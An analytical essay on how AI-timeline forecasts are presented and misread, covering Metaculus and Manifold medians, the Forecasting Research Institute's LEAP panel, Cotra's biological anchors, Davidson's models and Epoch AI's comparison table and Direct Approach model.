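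The betting site Manifold has its own copy of Metaculus's general AI question, with the same title, which resolves by the same criteria. Manifold displays an "expected" date of 2036.38, which is a mean, while the Metaculus date of 2030 is a median. Some of the gap is probably disagreement between the two crowds, and some must come from comparing a mean with a median on a lopsided curve, but readers can't tell from the two displays how much each contributes. Manifold's copy also has an older wording of the question-and-answer condition. Metaculus has since changed that wording, so its forecast history combines predictions made under slightly different rules.

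### What a line through the medians leaves out

A Metaculus question page has a history chart, which users can set to the last day, week or two months or to the question's whole life. Other writers often redraw the history as one line through the medians. The fall from about 50 years to about 5 in the graph that Ord reproduces comes from such a line. Copies of the general AI question from the past two years show what this leaves out:

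| When | Median | 25% to 75% | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 11.5 years |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 16.7 years |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | 12.2 years |
| Second half of 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 8.5 years |

Between October 2025 and about June 2026, the Metaculus median moved by four months, while the 75% date moved four years earlier and the 25% date moved five months later. Users had become much less inclined to expect a very late arrival. Some of the earliest dates had also passed without general AI, which moves the 25% date later even if nobody learns anything. On a chart of the median covering several years, this period would look flat, so readers would miss these changes.

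The medians from early 2025 and late 2026 are only 11 days apart, but between those dates the median moved out to mid-2033 and back. Someone who compared only the two medians would miss that movement. The forecast itself also seems to have changed, since the most recent range is three years narrower than the one from early 2025.

Redrawing the line in "years from now" adds another distortion. April 2030 was about five years away in early 2025 and about three and a half years away in late 2026, so a forecast that stayed at April 2030 appears to fall by a year and a half. This effect is tiny compared with a fall from 50 years to 5, but it accounts for the whole change over the past two years.

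### The panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) works more like a survey. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute also questions members of the public.

In the April and May 2026 wave, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming this happens, the year. Under its definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This event is quite different from the one on Metaculus because it doesn't require a robot to build anything.

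Multiplying by the median expert's 80% chance of agreement before 2100 turned the conditional 50% for 2050 into 40% overall. The same step works for the panel's other dates:

| By | Assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%. The middle column is then at 62.5% (50/80), halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. The median is therefore around 2057, about seven years after the headline date.

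The condition affects late dates much more than early ones. The overall 25% date is about 2042, only three years after the conditional one. But the overall 75% date corresponds to 93.75% in the middle column, which the published figures place only somewhere between 2065 and 2100. There is no overall 90% date in this century. Ignoring the condition therefore makes little difference to a reader who wants to know how soon to prepare, but it would badly mislead one who wants to know the chance of a very long wait.

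Three invented panelists show why these results are only approximate:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The medians of the two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panelists' own overall chances is 30%. With other answers, the product can be too low instead of too high. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each panelist's two figures and then taking the median, and publishing that result would be an improvement.

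### How the condition disappears

The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition correctly in its text but omits it from the heading, which describes the result as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), shows how easily this happens even to a careful reader. Lee criticizes the *State of AI Report* for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and praises forecasters who give a definition first. He reproduces the panel's performance and cost thresholds accurately, but then gives its median simply as 2050. This is only one Korean blog post, but Lee was checking for this kind of imprecision.

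The institute oversimplified another result in the same post. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below a given level. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030. In the heading, the institute wrote that "Experts predict" AI will do so by 2030. It is odd to call this a prediction, since the median expert thought it equally likely that AI wouldn't.

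The post also defines AGI in two ways. A footnote describes it as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, while the main text requires only a level that one in ten professionals already reaches. Someone who copied the footnote's definition would attach the panel's dates to a harder milestone than the one the panel forecast.

### A range that may leave out disagreement

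The panel's range of 2039 to 2065 probably measures something different from the Metaculus range, although both run from a 25% date to a 75% date. The institute's wording suggests that 2039 is the median of the experts' individual 25% dates, and 2065 the median of their 75% dates. If so, the range describes the typical expert's own uncertainty. The experts' 50% dates could be scattered across the whole century without changing the range, as long as the median 25% and 75% dates stayed the same.

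The institute's 2025 paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues) found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. If that split held for the AGI question, an aggregate curve would have twice the variance of a typical expert's curve and be about 1.4 times as wide. Including disagreement would then widen the panel's conditional range from 26 years to about 37. This estimate is rough, because the finding is an average over other questions from earlier waves. Still, the two ranges can't be compared to judge whether Metaculus users are more or less sure than the panel.

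A panel's figures also go out of date, so a reader has to check when the survey took place. For the end of 2026, the three groups of respondents gave medians of between 3 and 3.5 hours for the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while experts had underestimated it by less. That is a reason to wonder about the panel's later dates, though errors over 18 months can't show whether 2050 is wrong.

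### The 23% that was a share of votes

The institute has had to correct one result from the panel because of how it presented a percentage. For the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute's announcement of the results that November said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

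Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the experts had answered a different question. The institute had asked them "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. An answer of 23% is therefore a forecast of the share of panelists who will choose a scenario, not the probability that it will happen. Bouchard compared it to a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote. His chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it wouldn't be 55%.

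A little algebra shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert thinks that progress will really be rapid with probability $p$. She expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it is, and a share $b$ to choose it even if it isn't. The share she should expect overall is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose she answers 23%. If she expects 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody to see it when it doesn't, her own probability, $p$, is 38%. If she expects those shares to be 80% and 10%, $p$ is 19%. If she expects 90% and 20%, it is only 4%. Her answer equals $p$ in general only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. Even this assumes that she averaged over the possible outcomes. She might instead have guessed the vote only for the outcome she thought most likely, in which case we could infer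 very little about $p$ from her answer.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, defended the format in the comments under Bouchard's post, arguing that in 2030 there may be no neutral way to establish which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. Asking about the votes lets the institute score the forecasts and reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask about them, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities that the scenarios will come true. Murphy at first agreed only to add that each scenario was the "best matching" of the three, since a scenario can be the closest of the three without coming true.

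By 2 December 2025 the institute had gone further and reworded both the report and its announcement. In the new wording, the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This is accurate but much harder to understand than the original, and few readers want to know how a panel will vote.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, assumed far too much progress for the lowest option. This objection looks weaker now, because Todd found that nearly everyone underestimated the progress that followed. Murphy mentioned that some respondents already thought the slow scenario had arrived. The objection about vote shares, however, doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

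The 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake because the institute both asked for and reported the probability that a majority will agree. But experts are still predicting when a majority will agree that AGI has arrived, rather than when it will arrive. An expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040, and that most of her colleagues will take another five years to admit it, should answer 2045.

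## How did Open Philanthropy's reports show forecasts that depend on a model's assumptions?

Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy published three reports that each calculate an answer from stated assumptions. Readers can change an assumption and see how the answer changes. An expert panel's median of 2050, by contrast, comes without reasons, so a reader who thinks the experts have overlooked something can't work out how far it would move the date.

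Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. It has added a note to Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) that gives its former name and warns that some content may be outdated. The dates in all three reports are no longer current, but forecasters still present dates this way. The AI Futures Project, for example, has since built a model of the same general kind.

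### Six guesses about computing power

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The first step was to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows, so Cotra made six guesses, each anchored to the human brain, the genome or evolution, and gave each a weight:

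| Anchor | How much computation training needs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much as a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Enough for a roughly brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Enough for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
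| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | About as much as all animal brains performed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | 10% |

Each anchor has its own probability density curve over amounts of computation. The medians of the three "horizon" curves range from about $10^{31}$ to about $10^{38}$ arithmetic operations, a ten-million-fold difference that arises because the curves assume tasks of different lengths.

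Two features of these charts could mislead a reader who skipped the text. Cotra cut the smallest amounts of compute out of each distribution because, if they were enough, some company would already have built the system. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. The plotting software then scaled up what remained to fill the same area, so the curve became taller even though Cotra had lowered the anchor's probability. The chart of the combined distribution also has a hump that stands for "none of these". The hump keeps the other parts in proportion, but Cotra chose its position on the axis arbitrarily.

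### From computation to years

The probability for year $y$ is

$$P(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,F_{i,y}(C_y)$$

Here $C_y$ is the most computation that anyone would pay for in one training run that year, $w_i$ is the weight of anchor $i$, and $F_{i,y}(C_y)$ is the probability that this amount is enough with that year's algorithms if anchor $i$ is right. Calculating the sum for every year produces a cumulative curve. The survey of AI researchers uses the same vertical averaging, but here all six views come from one person.

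Cotra's public spreadsheet template shows how $C_y$ grows. It starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run, which buys $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations at $4 \times 10^{17}$ per dollar. Spending doubles every 2 years and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so the affordable amount grows by a factor of $2^5 \times 2^4 = 512$ in ten years. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation needed.

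Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the curve reaches 8% in 2030, 46% in 2050 and 78% in 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post that introduced many readers to the report, gives the median as 2052. The curve stays below 90% until 2100 because Cotra assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if none of the six anchors is high enough.

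Readers can change the weights to see how much the median depends on them. Cotra gave "none of these" a weight of 10% but thought that someone could defend 25%. If the other weights shrink in proportion, every point on the curve falls by a sixth, so the 2050 figure drops from 46% to 38%. The median shifts 12 years later, to about 2064, the year in which the old curve reached 60%.

Cotra published three completed spreadsheets, labelled best guess, conservative and aggressive, along with a template for readers' own inputs. The announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), also described a link to Elicit, a forecasting platform where readers could see other people's forecasts for individual inputs. These forecasts are more useful than a list of competing median timelines because they show which inputs people disagree about.

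Presenting a forecast this way only works if people use the inputs as intended. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a reader reran the model and adjusted the anchor weights to allow for pandemics, wars and other things the model leaves out. He suggested mostly ignoring the weights and looking at the final distribution. That is a reasonable way to reach a forecast, but others can't tell from his weights why he reached it.

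### Affordable, or built?

The curve shows when training becomes affordable. Cotra explained in a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she used this as a proxy for the date of arrival. The two dates could be far apart. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, pointed out on his blog Cold Takes that suitable training data might be very hard to get, which would delay arrival, or that a breakthrough in algorithms might make huge training runs unnecessary. He therefore warned against reading the model as "pinpointing" the most likely year. But his own lay summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, makes that reading tempting because it introduces the technical reports as "focused almost entirely on forecasting one number".

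Cotra had asked people not to share the draft by "just posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter", but compressed versions spread anyway. An AI-generated abstract of Cotra's report in an online bibliography gives a median of 2052 "with a range from 2036 to 2100" and doesn't define the range. Cotra's estimate was about a 15% probability before 2036, and the model gave 22% after 2100, so the range holds roughly 63% of the probability.

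### Four probabilities replace the model

In 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* presented Cotra's new forecasts as a short list: about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, the equivalent figures were about 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050.

The list is much easier to read than four long documents and a spreadsheet, and it gives the chance of early arrival directly. But readers can no longer see how each assumption affects the date. For instance, Cotra now thought the 2020 model had underestimated computation per dollar by nearly a factor of ten. Anyone could correct that cell in the spreadsheet and see how the forecast changed, but the update gives the correction in prose as one of many reasons, and the list shows only their combined effect.

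One of those reasons was a change in the milestone. In 2020 Cotra pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can. By 2022 it seemed enough to her for AI to automate most AI research work, which should happen sooner. So part of the ten-year shift in the median comes from forecasting an easier event.

A list of a few points also leaves the curve between them undefined. Elsewhere in the post, Cotra gave 10% by 2026. Combined with the list, this means the probability rises by an average of 1.25 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2030, then 3.3 points a year to 2036. Commenters who plotted the numbers found the dip between 2026 and 2030 implausible, and Cotra agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit high. Drawing the curve would probably have exposed the problem before publication.

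Cotra also described her forecast as having narrowed to the 24 years from 2026 to 2050. Those years contain half the probability, but they run from the 10% date to the 60% date. She explained this in a footnote and said she chose the range to keep attention on early dates. The usual 50% interval, from the 25% date to the 75% date, would start around 2033 and end some time after 2050.

Cotra later changed her dates again in an online comment. Her new dates work out to a chance of roughly 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, again for a weaker milestone than the one she used in 2020.

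### A model with a playground

In his 2023 report, Davidson builds on Cotra's framework but mainly estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate 100%. His central estimate is about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

Epoch AI coded the model and put it on a website, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In the site's "playground", readers can enter their own values and see how the forecast changes. They can also load a named setting, such as "best guess scenario", which fills in every value, and then change any they disagree with.

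This lets two people trace a disagreement to a specific number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, told readers they could roughly reproduce his own expectations at the time by loading the best-guess setting and changing the computation needed for AGI from $10^{36}$ operations to $3 \times 10^{29}$, about three million times less.

A run with fixed inputs produces a single path and a single set of dates, so a reader who loads the "best guess" inputs sees no uncertainty until she changes one and runs the model again.

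Listing the inputs separately also made it possible to find their errors later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checked Cotra and Davidson's inputs. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives about a fourfold improvement, and the actual rate gives more than two hundredfold. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on the other main components. A careful reader in 2020 could therefore have identified the weakest part of the model, but not from the final curve alone.

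### "Anywhere from 1% to 18%"

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) reports a probability of AGI by the end of 2036. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort and computing power went into the field and that nobody has built AGI. The reported probability is the one she should give.

The simplest version counts each year as one failed attempt. Let $f$ be the chance of success that she would have given to the first year, $N$ the number of failed years and $m$ the number of years ahead. In the version behind the 4% in the table below, her chance of AGI within those $m$ years is

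$$\frac{m}{1/f - 1 + N + m}$$

With $f = 1/300$, 64 years without AGI and 16 years to go, the probability of AGI is 16/379, or about 4%. With $f = 1/2$, as in Laplace's rule for events with no track record, it is 20%. Davidson rejects this value of $f$ because it would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research.

An attempt could also be a given percentage increase in total researcher-years or in the computation used to train the largest systems. Davidson shows how the probability of AGI by 2036 depends on this choice and on the first-attempt chance:

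| What counts as an attempt | Low first chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

This is a very good display. Readers can see the effect of the first-attempt chance by reading across the first three columns, and the effect of redefining an attempt by reading down a column. A reader who thinks computing power drives progress can go straight to the bottom row.

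Davidson then mixes these versions using weights set by intuition, and lowers the weight of any version that made 64 years without AGI surprising. The results appear as three columns:

| | Low-end | Central | High-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt chance, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of serious research | 1956 | 1956 (85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (20%) or 2000 (80%) |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
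| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The summary gives a central estimate of 8%, but says other plausible choices lead to "anywhere from 1% to 18%". It describes the inputs as highly subjective, "hence the large confidence interval".

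That phrase invites a misreading. Unlike an 80% interval, "1% to 18%" has no probability attached to it, because Davidson never estimated how likely each column is to be right. Suppose a reader does so herself, and gives 25% to the low-end column, 50% to the central one and 25% to the high-end one. Her chance of AGI by 2036 is then

$$0.25 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 8\% + 0.25 \times 18\% = 8.75\%$$

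She ends up with one probability, which already includes her doubts about the inputs.

The ends of the 1% to 18% range aren't limits either, since the first table has three entries above 18%, the highest being 28%. The range also doesn't show how widely the dates are spread. In the central column, the 10% date falls after 2036 and even the 25% date falls after 2100, so most of the probability lies beyond this century or on "never".

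It is also harder to see why the result changes in the three-column table than in the first, because almost every input differs between columns. Rough arithmetic with the first table suggests that the higher first-attempt chance accounts for about half of the rise from 8% to 18%. Readers can't work this out from the three columns alone, but they can with the interactive tool Tom Adamczewski built to accompany the report.

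### Other people's inputs in Cotra's model

Hadshar's post, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much a range of forecasts across a model's settings can leave out. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked superforecasters about the price of computation, spending on the largest training runs and progress in algorithms. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need. With the superforecasters' median answers, the model gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with 32% for their most aggressive answers and 7% for their most conservative.

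Hadshar writes that the aggressive and conservative results "can be considered equivalent" to a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. This is doubtful because each result combines extreme values of several inputs. If three inputs were independent and had equal effects that added up, setting all three to the ends of their 90% intervals would produce an interval of about 99.6%. An interval for a median, like the narrow band in the AI researchers' survey, also doesn't describe the range of dates when the milestone might arrive.

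Using the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%, which is lower than the 7% that the model gave for 2050 with the most conservative inputs. Some of that gap comes from the definition, since the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. But when the institute asked about AGI instead, the answer was still only 13%. Hadshar thinks it unlikely that the superforecasters would have accepted the model's assumptions, and varying its three inputs could not have revealed such a disagreement.

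## What happens when Epoch AI puts different forecasts in one table?

In January 2023 Epoch AI converted ten forecasts to a common form and put them in one table. Before that, anyone who wanted to compare Open Philanthropy's models with a survey or with Metaculus had to find and convert each figure themselves. Five of the forecasts came from models: Cotra's 2020 report, Davidson's semi-informative priors, and three that extrapolate from important discoveries in AI, from progress towards simulating a human brain, and from past jumps in economic growth. The other five were judgments by Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Metaculus users, the AI researchers surveyed in 2022, and eight members of Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team.

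| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2031 | 2052 | >2100 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | 2044 | >2100 | >2100 |
| Discoveries in AI | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 2060 | >3000 | >3000 |
| Brain simulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2047 | 2064 | >2100 |
| Jumps in growth ("phase transitions") | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | 2042 | >2100 | >3100 |
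| **Average of models** | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |
| Cotra's 2022 update | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 |
| **Average of judgments** | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

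Eight Epoch AI staff members supplied the weights, which reflect how much they trusted each forecast. The table doesn't combine its upper and lower halves into one overall forecast. This is sensible because the people whose forecasts appear in the lower half had often read the models in the upper half.

These numbers are out of date. The Metaculus row dates from October 2022, and the site's median has since moved about nine years earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress.

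### Why have both kinds of column?

A quantile is uninformative when it falls past the end of the scale. The median for semi-informative priors is ">2100", which would be true whether the chance of arrival this century was 49% or 2%. The probability columns show that it is 20%.

Quantiles show differences in the tail more clearly than the probability columns do. Metaculus and Samotsvety never differ by more than six percentage points in those columns, but Metaculus's 90% date is 2193 and Samotsvety's is 2104. Both curves are nearly flat by then, so a few points of probability take decades to accumulate. The forecasts therefore look almost identical in the probability columns alone but very different in the 90% dates alone.

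Together the columns give six points on a cumulative probability curve, enough to sketch the whole forecast. Samotsvety's points are 10% by 2024, 28% by 2030, 50% by 2043, 60% by 2050, 89% by 2100 and 90% by 2104.

The two sets of columns also let readers check whether each row is consistent. The "phase transitions" row is not, because it gives a probability of 8% by 2050 but puts the 10% date at 2042, and a cumulative probability can't fall over time. A straight line between the row's values for 2050 and 2100 would put the 10% date around 2058, but the table doesn't show which figure is wrong.

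### How Karnofsky got a 24% chance by 2030

Karnofsky had published three probabilities for transformative AI: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In Epoch AI's table, he appears to give 10% by 2024, the year after the review came out, and 24% by 2030.

To fill in the cells he hadn't supplied, Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve, the same family that AI Impacts uses for its survey. It fitted the curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. Two points fix a gamma curve exactly, and refitting these two gives a shape $k$ of about 0.5. With $t$ counted in years from 2022, the chance of arrival is then roughly

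$$F(t) = \operatorname{erf}\left(\sqrt{t/167}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, a close relative of the bell curve. Whenever $k$ is below 1, a gamma density is highest at the very start and only falls from there. The fitted curve therefore makes 2022 the most likely time for transformative AI to arrive. Karnofsky never suggested this. It follows from his giving only 17 points of probability to the four decades after 2060. A gamma curve can be that flat late on, having already reached 50%, only if it did most of its climbing early.

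Fitting the 2036 and 2060 figures instead, and treating "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, gives a very different beginning:

| By | What Karnofsky wrote | Curve through 2060 and 2100 | Curve through 2036 and 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | nothing | 24% | 3% |
| 2036 | more than 10% | 32% | 10% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | 67% | 89% |

Neither curve fits all three of his statements well. Epoch AI's curve gives 32%, which is consistent with "more than 10%", but hardly anyone who believed 32% would put it that way. Epoch AI may have left "more than 10%" out of the fit because it is only a lower bound.

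Epoch AI put interpolated values in italics and warned that the method would miss some of what forecasters believed. A separate note about Karnofsky mentions the ignored 2036 figure and repeats the warning. But the note is far below the table, and the italics disappear when someone copies the table as plain text, so readers could miss that only two of the six figures in Karnofsky's row, the 2060 median and the 67%, are his own.

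A better row would have given Karnofsky's 10% date as "<2036" and left the 2030 column blank. The table already uses entries such as ">2100" for dates known only to fall after a certain year. This row would have been accurate, though the blank would have made averaging harder.

Other rows have milder versions of the problem. The 97% by 2100 in Cotra's row isn't among the four probabilities she listed in her update, and presumably comes from a fitted curve too. Even Samotsvety's row is a recalculation. Atkinson, who updated the review with the team's newer forecasts, refitted each member's answers, combined them differently, and got slightly different results from the team's own.

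### What the averages depend on

The two averages use different formulas. For the models, Epoch AI took an ordinary weighted average of the curves, and for the judgments it took the weighted geometric mean of odds. Its argument for the ordinary average is that each model starts from different assumptions, so the overall probability is

$$P(\text{arrival}) = \sum_i P(\text{assumptions}_i)\,P(\text{arrival} \mid \text{assumptions}_i)$$

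with the staff's weights standing in for the first term. This is correct if exactly one of the five sets of assumptions is true. The weights add up to 1, so they leave nothing for the possibility that all five models are wrong, although Cotra had kept back 10% for just that possibility inside her own model.

The models' average also can't be reproduced from the rows above it. The average for 2030 is 8%, the same as the highest of the five probabilities, but weighting the printed values gives 6%. The difference arises because Epoch AI averaged fitted curves rather than the printed values, and the gamma curve fitted to Cotra's model rises too early, to around 12% or more by 2030. The error is small and has the same cause as Karnofsky's.

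An appendix lists the weights that each of the eight anonymous staff members gave, so readers can see how much the average depends on whom they trust. The weight on Cotra's 2020 model ranges from 0.14 to 0.83. Applying individual weights to the printed probabilities gives:

| Whose weights | Models, by 2050 | Models, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The person who trusted Cotra's model least | 16% | 33% |
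| The person who trusted it most | 41% | 68% |

One colleague's median would fall within this century and the other's after it. The judgments are much closer together, so an ordinary average of them gives between 54% and 59% by 2050, no matter whose weights it uses.

Epoch AI warns that the choice of averaging method matters even more than the weights, which is true in the far tail but not at the dates in the table. For 2050, the ordinary average of the models' printed probabilities is 29% (the published 27% comes from the fitted curves), and their geometric mean of odds is 24%. In the 2200s, the fitted curve for Cotra's model gets extremely close to 100%, and the geometric mean gives near-certainty so much influence that the average would pass 90% in that century. The ordinary average would not pass 90% until 3022, and neither date is trustworthy.

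With a geometric mean, an error in one row can also change the average for the whole group. If Karnofsky's entry for 2030 were 3% instead of 24%, the average of the judgments would drop from about 24% to 19%, even though his weight is only 0.12.

### One heading for several events

The probability columns share the heading "TAI/AGI" (transformative AI or artificial general intelligence), but the rows forecast different things. Cotra's 2020 model estimates when training a transformative system becomes affordable. The AI researchers were asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The brain simulation row concerns a different technology, and Epoch AI suggests reading it as something like a latest date for AI if other methods fail or prove very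 slow. The growth row applies to AI only if AI causes the next jump in growth.

Because the rows forecast different events, Epoch AI advises taking their averages with "an extra pinch of salt." But the table still shows the averages in the same format as the individual forecasts, and a median of 2045 isn't the date of any event that someone could check. A column naming the event each row forecasts would have helped more than the warning.

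The difficulty persists in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, an April 2026 chart of many people's forecasts. The chart is, by its own admission, "pretty generous" about which definitions count as AGI, and its 80% intervals are guesses for people who gave their uncertainty in some other form.

Asking everyone the same question avoids both problems. *AI Timelines*, a written discussion between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Epoch AI's Ege Erdil, opens with their median forecasts for how long it will take to automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra's was 13 years, Kokotajlo's 4 and Erdil's 40. The tenfold gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil can't come from different definitions. Epoch AI couldn't ask everyone the same question because it was summarizing existing forecasts.

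### An adjustable chart that stopped adjusting

Later in 2023 Epoch AI built a forecast of its own that readers could alter. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* resembles Cotra's model but replaces the biological anchors with a test of scientific writing. It estimates how much computation would produce an AI whose papers a human judge couldn't tell from a scientist's. A computer draws a value for every uncertain input, runs the world forward, and repeats this many times. The probability of transformative AI by year $t$ is the share of runs in which

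$$A_t \, I_t \, F_t > T$$

where $I_t$ is spending on the largest training run, $F_t$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, $A_t$ is the gain from better algorithms, and $T$ is the computation required.

The results appear in the same six columns as the 2023 review: 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a 10% date of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% date of 2084. A run with uncertain inputs therefore gives a full distribution. This is an improvement on the takeoff model that Epoch AI had coded for Davidson, in which each run gave a single path.

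Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes what happened when a group of professional AI scenario researchers tried the settings in 2024. The default median was 2033 at the time.

| Change | New median |
|---|---|
| Human judges need 5 to 100 times as much text as an ideal judge (default: 6.6 to 433 times) | 2039 |
| The AI must fool the judge over ten times as much text | 2057 |
| Human judges need only 2 to 5 times as much text as an ideal judge | 2076 |

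Convergence Analysis found none of these values wildly implausible and had no strong intuition about which were right. A non-specialist would find it even harder to choose a setting, which requires an opinion on how much slower people are than a perfect statistician at spotting machine-written papers. Epoch AI describes that input as perhaps the most subjective in the model.

Trying different settings can also mislead. Changes meant to make the forecast earlier barely moved the median, and the earliest the group could produce was 2025. The default median was already close to the present, and by default the model takes into account that transformative AI hadn't arrived yet, so there was little room for earlier dates and plenty for later ones. That mostly explains the lopsided results, but someone who tried a few settings each way could conclude that the default was at the early end of what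 was reasonable.

The model's output varies slightly between runs, even with the same inputs. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar averaged five runs for each result. Three of about 50 runs gave a median after 2100, decades away from the others, and Hadshar discarded them as a probable glitch after consulting Epoch AI. A visitor who ran the model once and got one of these results could not have known that it was unusual.

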